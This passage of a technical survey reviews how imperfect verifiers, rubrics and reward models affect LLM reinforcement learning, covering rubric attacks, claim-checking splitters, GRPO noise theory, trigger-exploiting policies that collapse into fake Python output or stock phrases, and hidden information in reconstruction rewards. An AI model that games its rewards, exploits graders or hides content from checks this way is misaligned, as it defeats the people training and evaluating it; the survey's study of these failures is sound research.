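In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training under GPT-4o-mini should stop. Training too long did only modest harm, however. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 percentage points of panel score, compared with at most 0.13 for stopping at the gap's peak.

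The signal cannot detect a bad rubric, because its target is whatever the policy writes when it follows the rubric. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which would suggest that nothing was wrong.

### When the verifier is right and the rubric is wrong

The comparison without rubrics gave a different picture of those runs. In medicine with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the panel models preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

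| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' instructions partly explain this. They describe padding as a fault and require a long list with several errors to score below a short accurate answer. After training, the policy's responses were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters against 2,086), so their scores were bound to fall. A user who wants thorough coverage might disagree with the judges about conciseness, but is unlikely to disagree about factual correctness.

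The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward a response for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid something held 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. During training, the share of the first group that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%), which a stock sentence can often satisfy.

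Responses that met more of the "contains something" criteria also made more false claims. But the share of claims that were false was essentially unrelated to how many of these criteria a response met, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims.

HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and prohibitions. On its prompts, the same training lowered the overall rating by 0.24 points, compared with the 1.02-point drop described above. This fits the explanation, but the prompts also differ, and the researchers did not test it by retraining the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

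A better verifier helps even when the rubric is flawed. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Only a better rubric can fix the drop that remains under an accurate verifier.

### Attacking generated rubrics

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubric writers on 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. Answering honestly requires pointing this out. Each task comes with a certificate, hidden from the rubric writer, that lists permitted and prohibited claims.

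In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an attacking answer, designed to score well whether or not it is honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the attacking answer and an honest reference answer using only the rubric. Claude Opus 5 then checks the attacking answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

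One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, given as a single percentage without hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention because no trial exists. The error was in this rubric, which treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect. Haiku applied the rubric as written, so the attacking answer of 0.0% scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

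On the 150 tasks that all eleven writers attempted, the share of rubrics that attackers exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks the range was 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues had selected these tasks because at least two of three reference writers failed on them. Attackers exploited a crude rubric that just rewards decisive answers on 64% of the hard tasks, and they exploited the rubrics of seven of the eleven writers more often. They never exploited rubrics based on the certificates, partly because the same certificates define what counts as a violation.

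Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5.

Luck also affected whether a rubric was exploited. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks some rubrics were exploited and others were not. If a developer generates one rubric per prompt and keeps it throughout training, an exploitable rubric causes a systematic error on that prompt.

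The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept one set of rubrics, attacks and scores fixed, the exploited share was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The attacker can also read the rubric, which a policy in training cannot do. These rates therefore measure how many rubrics have a weakness, and training might not find all of them.

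### Repairing rubrics before training

The same kind of attack can improve a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an attacker writes a response that satisfies every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a separate quality judge confirms the flaw, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed response now loses credit and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three rounds without an accepted change.

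In the simplest example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds a check on Paris's location.

Yang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gives the better of two responses the higher score, with ties counting as half. Rubrics written directly by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 70.11% across nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for the strongest competing method and 77.09% for the repaired rubrics. The average number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark), so the gain did not come from longer lists.

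Writing out the flawed response mattered. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible weaknesses, and 72.80% when it wrote responses that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate flaw.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the benefit varied by policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with directly written rubrics and 24.3% after training with repaired ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%.

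The repaired rubrics still misorder almost a quarter of pairs. One limit is that the same language model acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a factual error in the model can survive every round or even enter the rubric as a new criterion. Another is that each repair adds a check for a specific error, so a rubric that checks whether a response places Paris in Europe can still miss a wrong figure for the city's population.

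### When the checks come from the response

Claim checking divides the work in a similar way, but the checks come from the response instead of the prompt. One model splits the response into factual claims, a search step retrieves evidence for each, and a verifier decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If S of the T claims are supported, the response's precision is S/T.

The way a sentence is split can make a good verifier err in two ways. Suppose a sentence states a scientist's birthplace, birth year and two prizes, and the year is wrong. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole, the verifier may accept it because most of the retrieved evidence agrees with it. If the splitter cuts it into many fragments, some lose the context needed to check them. When a sentence passes only if every fragment does, each extra fragment also adds a chance of a wrong rejection, as with rubrics in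 which every check has to pass.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the fineness of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of separate facts),

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. Different verifiers were most confident at different levels. With retrieved evidence, Llama3-8B did best on single facts, while a T5 model trained for fact-checking did best on claims with four. No single way of splitting can suit both.

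Lu and colleagues then trained a small network, DyDecomp, to decide whether to split each claim further, using the change in the verifier's confidence as the reward. Compared with existing splitters, it raised confidence by 0.07 on average, and raised accuracy by 0.12 on claims with two or four facts from the search service PerplexityAI.

On claims from ChatGPT, however, higher confidence did not bring higher accuracy. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, replacing the splitting prompt from FActScore, a widely used claim checker, with DyDecomp raised confidence from 0.616 to 0.644 but lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 65.2%. With several other splitters, accuracy was exactly 83.5% on these claims and 39.2% on the corresponding PerplexityAI claims, which would happen if the chain rejected every claim and those were the shares of false claims. DyDecomp may simply have made the chain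 more likely to accept claims, which raises accuracy when most claims are true and lowers it when most are false.

A later comparison supports this. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tested several splitters on six sets of claims and responses, mostly with the same verifier:

| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
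| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since DyDecomp ran with its own verifier and some figures for the two prompts come from earlier work. But the results on long responses from Microsoft's chatbot show that too little splitting lets unsupported responses through. DyDecomp accepted 93.7% of the supported responses but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones, for a J of 0.02. The trained splitter was better balanced, accepting 61.1% and catching 50.0%, but its J of 0.11 is still close to uninformative.

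Magomere and colleagues also trained splitters with the verifier's accuracy as almost the only reward, and these splitters produced fewer, coarser claims. In one such run, macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on biographies like those in training but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on general-knowledge responses. Adding a checklist for the quality of each claim and first training the splitter on examples from a larger model prevented most of this drop.

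Even the better splitter still depended partly on the verifier it was trained with. On multi-sentence claims from ChatGPT, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) was 81.6% with that verifier but 65.9% with a different one, below the 69.7% of an untrained splitter.

### What a claim-checking reward pays for

A policy trained for precision can raise its reward by leaving out uncertain claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that optimising precision tends to produce shorter, less detailed responses. To counter this, the paper's reward also scores detail and relevance.

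*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained models with this method and four others, and found that this method's main term, S/(1 + T), rewards padding. A biography with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 10/21, or 0.48. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 15/26, or 0.58. The relevance term was too weak to offset the increase.

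Amatya and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking because 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such filler. But that was the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers, which ranged up to 45%. Filler clearly raises the reward, but there is little sign that training made it more common. Longer training might have, since this run used only a tenth of the original training steps.

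The opposite fault appeared in FAITH, a method whose training favours very short answers. It had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per response.

The evidence matters as much as the split, because a true claim for which the search finds no support gets the same verdict as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the methods' ranking changed. In an audit of 300 claims, the automatic verdict was right for 97% of accepted claims but only 65% of rejected ones, counting only those on which two human annotators agreed. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%.

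The splitter also adds random error. When the responses were scored twice, it produced the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them. The gains from training were small by comparison. No method clearly beat the untrained model, except for FAITH's one-sentence answers and a gain of 0.017 in one combined measure of precision and detail.

### Questions answered by a vision model

Chains that check generated pictures by asking questions also depend on how one model writes the questions. Ramos and colleagues measured the effect of assuming that every correct answer is yes. They compared two scoring rules on captions that mention something absent, using the same questions and the same vision model, Qwen3.5-27B. The rule that expects a yes chose the right caption 19.1% of the time, worse than chance. Their agreement rule, described earlier, chose correctly 88.3% of the time.

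If p_v is the probability of a yes from the picture and p_t the probability of a yes from the caption, their score for one question is approximately

a = p_v p_t + (1 − p_v)(1 − p_t).

In the earlier example of a street without cars, suppose a faithful picture gives p_v = 0.05 for the question about cars and the caption gives p_t = 0.03. A rule that treats yes as the correct answer scores the picture 0.05, while the agreement rule scores it about 0.92. The vision model made no mistake, so the difference comes from which answer each rule treats as correct.

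The agreement rule raised correlation with human ratings from 0.546 to 0.671 on one benchmark but lowered it from 0.636 to 0.612 on another. It also uses the same model for both answers. If that model misreads a word in the caption and makes the matching mistake about the picture, the two answers agree and the picture gets full credit.

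## When do wrong rewards only slow training, and when do they change what is learned?

Random errors mostly cancel out over the thousands of rewards in a training run, so they slow learning, but systematic errors can change what the policy learns.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues worked out how random errors affect GRPO when the verifier returns 1 or 0. Suppose a share p of the policy's answers to a prompt are bad. Let TPR be the share of good answers that the verifier accepts and FPR the share of bad answers that it accepts. In a large group, the average reward is

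q = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR,

and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ, so good answers get an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and bad answers get (FPR − q)/σ. The gap between them is

(TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ.

With η for the learning rate, the share of bad answers then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

If J is above 0, bad answers become rarer. If J is 0, training doesn't push the policy in either direction on average. If J is below 0, the policy learns to answer wrongly.

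The three-stage chain from earlier, with 10% error at each stage, accepts 75.6% of good answers and 24.4% of bad ones, so its J is 0.512. Its effect on learning speed depends on how hard the prompt is for the policy:

| Share of bad answers | σ without errors | σ with the chain's errors | Learning speed relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
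| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. This holds when about half the answers are bad, but on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, the chain's errors make learning about eight times slower.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks and flipping the unit-test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, the results were:

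| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula can explain this, because about 87% of answers were bad at the start. J/σ is then about 1.56 with only false negatives, which make rewards rare (σ is about 0.19), and 0.68 with only false positives (σ is about 0.44). Rad and colleagues' formulas for late training, to which they connect the result, predict the opposite, since J/σ becomes larger with false positives once most answers are good. False positives also did more harm in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which used vision-language models to reward agents in simulated environments.

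The theory also predicts that any J above 0 eventually leads to the same final accuracy. Two passes through the data are too few to test this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems with random verifier errors, and the gap in accuracy persisted despite much more compute. However, the extra compute went into sampling more answers per prompt rather than longer training.

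The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the original model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Rad and colleagues show that when the penalty is strong, the total improvement is proportional to J/σ. Random errors then lower the final accuracy as well as the speed of training. Krestenitis and colleagues use such a penalty in their caption training.

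Some models tolerate random errors much better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4.

### Errors that occur together

Errors may also affect several answers at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on basic Python problems with three unit tests each. For every problem, the policy wrote 16 programs, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The researchers flipped 10% of the test results on average, but varied which results flipped together. The scores for Qwen3 8B, measured with correct tests, were:

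| Results that flip together | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all 16 programs | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test for all 16 programs | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All tests for one program | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Each result separately | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Flips that affected the whole group did the least harm. Flipping every result turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

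(1 − f)A + f(−A) = (1 − 2f)A.

When the verifier flips 20% of rewards, the average training update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Individual flips can still change the order of the answers within a group. Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and the others get about −0.58 each. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, both accepted answers get an advantage of 1.

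Plesner and colleagues repeated the whole-group flips at several rates, with three to six runs at each. They averaged the scores at two fixed points late in training, and compared them with training on correct tests:

| Flip rate | Change in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

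The losses at flip rates up to 30% are small, but the intervals are consistent with a loss of three or four points. The intervals also reflect only variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems. Flipping left part of the reward signal intact, because the researchers never reversed the fixed penalty of −0.25 for programs without a proper code block.

Errors in real chains are probably more harmful than whole-group flips. In a redrawing chain, an unlucky picture usually affects only one caption, like flipping all the results for one program. A faulty rubric criterion affects every response to a prompt, like flipping one test. But the criterion remains faulty each time the prompt comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up.

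Another experiment replaced the real tests with verifiers, language models that predicted whether a program would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. The run with the smaller verifier peaked early and then declined, while the scores the verifier gave kept rising.

The smaller verifier's lower precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, could be an effect of its policy getting worse as well as a cause. Each verifier judged only the programs of the policy trained with it, and precision depends on how many of those programs are correct. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones has a precision of 95% if 80% of the programs are correct, but 76% if only 40% are. The verifiers may also have made different kinds of errors, and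 each result comes from a single run, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

### Errors that the policy can learn

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors using sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could start with a perfect verifier, add one error pattern at a time and track the policy's true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps and found three outcomes. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with the perfect verifier but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stalls well below that level, and in a collapse, it falls.

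| Error added to the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Randomly rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
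| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%. The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. OLMo reached 80.0% but was still 13.5 points short when training ended, so "delay" probably understates the effect.

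Systematic false negatives caused only a delay, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector didn't classify as English. Both models could then learn arithmetic from mostly correct rewards. If there is no way around the error, as when a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there.

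The policy learns to trigger false positives. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, the policy soon produced close answers almost every time. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned a reward, so the rewards within a group were equal and GRPO had nothing to learn from.

The words "Certainly" and "python" led to different outcomes because they came with different ways of answering. Responses that began with "Certainly" usually continued with correct step-by-step arithmetic. Responses containing "python" gave Python-like code followed by an invented output, because the model could not run the code.

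To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. A positive C means that outputs with the trigger are better than average for their prompt. The researchers then used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Four of them show the pattern:

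| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Common and rare phrases with a positive C both led to plateaus. A rare phrase with a negative C tended to disappear as the policy learned to answer correctly, but a common one took over. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum.

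The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another experiment, the researchers made the verifier accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The initial false-positive rate fell, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. However, an instruction-tuned Qwen model trained normally with the "python" trigger because it never wrote the word.

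### Why a positive J did not prevent collapse

Even with the "python" trigger, the verifier accepts every right answer, so its true-positive rate is 1 and J cannot fall below 0. According to Rad and colleagues' formula, accuracy should rise or at worst stall, but Qwen's fell from 20.6% to 0.6%.

The formula fails here because it holds only when all bad answers are equally likely to earn a reward. With the trigger, a bad answer containing "python" always earns 1, and any other bad answer earns 0. Writing code therefore earns 1 every time, while working through the sum earns 1 only when the result is right, which happens about one time in five at first. Even a policy that was right 90% of the time would earn more by writing code.

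Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that worked only some of the time. When the trigger "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

The same comparison suggests why. A trigger that works 80% of the time earns an average reward of about 0.8, so working through the sum earns more once the policy is right more than 80% of the time. For a trigger that works half the time, the threshold is 50%. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage (C) that was too low, but C depends only on true rewards, so making the trigger less reliable does not change it.

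Random errors elsewhere in a chain would not give the same protection. If a later component flips 20% of all verdicts, the trigger's average reward falls from 1 to 0.8. But a policy that is right 90% of the time then averages 0.74, so the trigger still gets a higher reward.

These results are compatible with the theory of Rad and colleagues, whose experiments held the error rates fixed. When the policy can influence those rates, J changes during training. It rises if the policy learns to avoid false negatives, and falls towards 0 if the policy learns to get rewards for near misses. The "python" runs show that monitoring J is not enough, because J can stay at or above 0 while accuracy collapses.

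Ordinary verifiers can also cause collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which stock openings easily fooled the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up consisting of the words "Thought Process:". But not every systematic false positive is easy to exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with unit tests that accepted some incorrect programs. These false positives inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the policy did not produce more incorrect programs that passed the tests over 800 steps.

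A few correct rewards can prevent a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, most plateaus became delays. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Reward models trained on flipped pairs

In preference data, a systematic error can reverse what a reward model learns about a certain kind of pair. Random flips can shrink the margin between the scores of preferred and rejected responses without reversing it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a dataset of human preferences and trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with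 up to 30% flipped. But the smaller model's average margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

The earlier formula for the margin that a reward model learns shows why label errors shrink the margin before they change which response scores higher. If 90% of the original labels for some kind of pair favour the better response, the margin is 2.20. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces the 90% to 74% and the margin to 1.05, but the better response still scores higher.

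A uniformly smaller margin does no harm in best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the candidates, or in GRPO without a drift penalty, which rescales the rewards anyway. It matters when training weighs the reward against a fixed penalty for drifting, because halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Smaller margins also make it easier for other errors in the reward model to reverse the candidates' order.

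Wu tested best-of-n selection with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, measuring quality with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels rather than with human judgments. As the share of flipped labels rose, the benefit of selection shrank, and at 50% it disappeared. Even then, the selected response's score under the corrupted reward model kept rising with the number of candidates. The reward model trained with half its labels flipped also favored longer responses more strongly, with a correlation between score and length of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. A reward model's preference for length therefore does not necessarily come from its labels.

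The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because close pairs should carry little information. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what the reward model learns, but doesn't show how. The result matters for redrawing chains because their flips are concentrated in close pairs. It is a worst case for them, though, because scatter alone reverses at most half of such pairs, and reversing nearly all of them requires a bias.

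Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checked common preference datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that a classifier trained on the same data would not predict. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which humans had labelled, but only 6% in UltraFeedback, which a language model had labelled. A classifier can learn to predict a consistent bias, which Cleanlab could then miss, so the low figure does not show that the model's labels are more accurate.

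Pan and colleagues' training method, SelectiveRM, has a similar limit. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts and excludes a fixed share of the data where they conflict most. This can remove isolated mistakes. But if a chain makes the same mistake on many similar texts, the wrong labels agree with one another, so the method is unlikely to exclude them.

### Correcting for known error rates

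If a verifier's errors are random and the rates are known, the rewards can be corrected. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two such methods. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward r with an estimate that is right on average:

r̂ = (r − FPR)/J.

For the three-stage chain, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.244)/0.512, or about 1.48, and a rejected one gets about −0.48. The average reward is then exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. But the correction multiplies the random variation by 1/J, so the corrected reward is very noisy when J is small.

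In GRPO, normalisation cancels the correction if the correction comes first, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction afterwards. Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the verifier wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise estimates the probability that a reward is flipped and corrects for it, which improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

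Preference losses allow a similar correction. If every label has the same probability e of being flipped, then

L_corrected = [(1 − e)·L(labelled order) − e·L(reverse order)] / (1 − 2e)

equals the loss on correct labels on average. At a flip rate of 40%, roughly how often the raw caption chain disagrees with existing labels, the two losses get weights of 3 and −2. Training then depends on the difference between two large, noisy terms.

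Using one average error rate for all pairs can also make systematic errors worse. Suppose a chain flips 25% of pairs overall but 60% of the pairs in which one caption is vague. For those vague pairs, correcting with e = 0.25 raises the weight on the wrong order from 60% to 70%. It also overcorrects for pairs that the chain rarely flips. Avoiding this requires a separate error rate for each kind of pair, which means knowing where the chain goes wrong.

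Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested corrections on errors that depend on the question. They put a model's own wrong answers into the answer key for mathematics problems. A policy that makes the same mistake is then rewarded for it, as when a captioner and a decoder both mix up alligators and crocodiles. With half of the answers wrong, no method tested, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, did noticeably better than plain GRPO, and all ended more than three points below training on correct answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

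Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with errors made by people. They corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Can meaningless rewards improve a model?

The theory implies that training on a reward with J = 0 should produce no learning on average, but Shao and colleagues found an apparent exception in 2025. Rewards assigned at random improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewards for wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

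Zhu and Kang dispute the part about wrong answers. They rechecked the supposedly all-wrong answer key and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. After they removed the correct answers, training did no better than rewarding any answer in the right format, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with a correct key. They also trained with random numbers as the answer key, which left the model worse than before training. This differs from rewarding responses by coin toss, which rewards half of them, because a random number almost never matches the policy's answer.

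Several explanations for the random-reward result remain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how far GRPO moves the model in one step. Clipping can favour responses that the model already finds likely, and for Qwen these often include useful code-style reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less varied and carries too little signal to explain the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also casts doubt on code reasoning as a general explanation, because spurious rewards helped Llama on two types of logic puzzle even though it almost never used code.

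Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to specific layers that it links to memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

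In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model received strings of random tokens instead of mathematics problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. When the prompt kept its usual instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. That figure comes from the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show the typical effect of random updates. The paper argues that the model could already solve many of these problems, and that some random updates happened to make it use that ability more often. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

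This is consistent with the theory. When J = 0, the updates average out to zero, but each one still changes the model because GRPO computes it from a small group of answers. Individual runs can therefore drift a long way, and some drift towards abilities the model already has. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a reward contains useful information. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the improvement with that from runs using random or format-only rewards, on more than one model family and on benchmarks published after the models' training data was collected.

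## What can a model learn to exploit in a reconstruction reward?

A reconstruction reward measures whether the decoder can recover the input, not whether the candidate is true or readable. For a photograph x and a frozen decoder G, a policy with unlimited training and no drift penalty would settle on

y* = argmax_y d_img(x, G(y)),

which is whatever text makes G draw the most similar picture. An accurate caption should come close, because image generators learn from captioned pictures. But a false statement or a string of odd keywords earns the same reward if G draws the same picture from it.

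### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a 2017 image-translation system, shows how much a candidate's actual content can differ from what it appears to contain. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, another, G, turns maps into photographs, and both train at the same time. Two further networks train F and G to produce outputs that look like real maps and photographs, and a reconstruction loss penalises any difference between a photograph x and G(F(x)).

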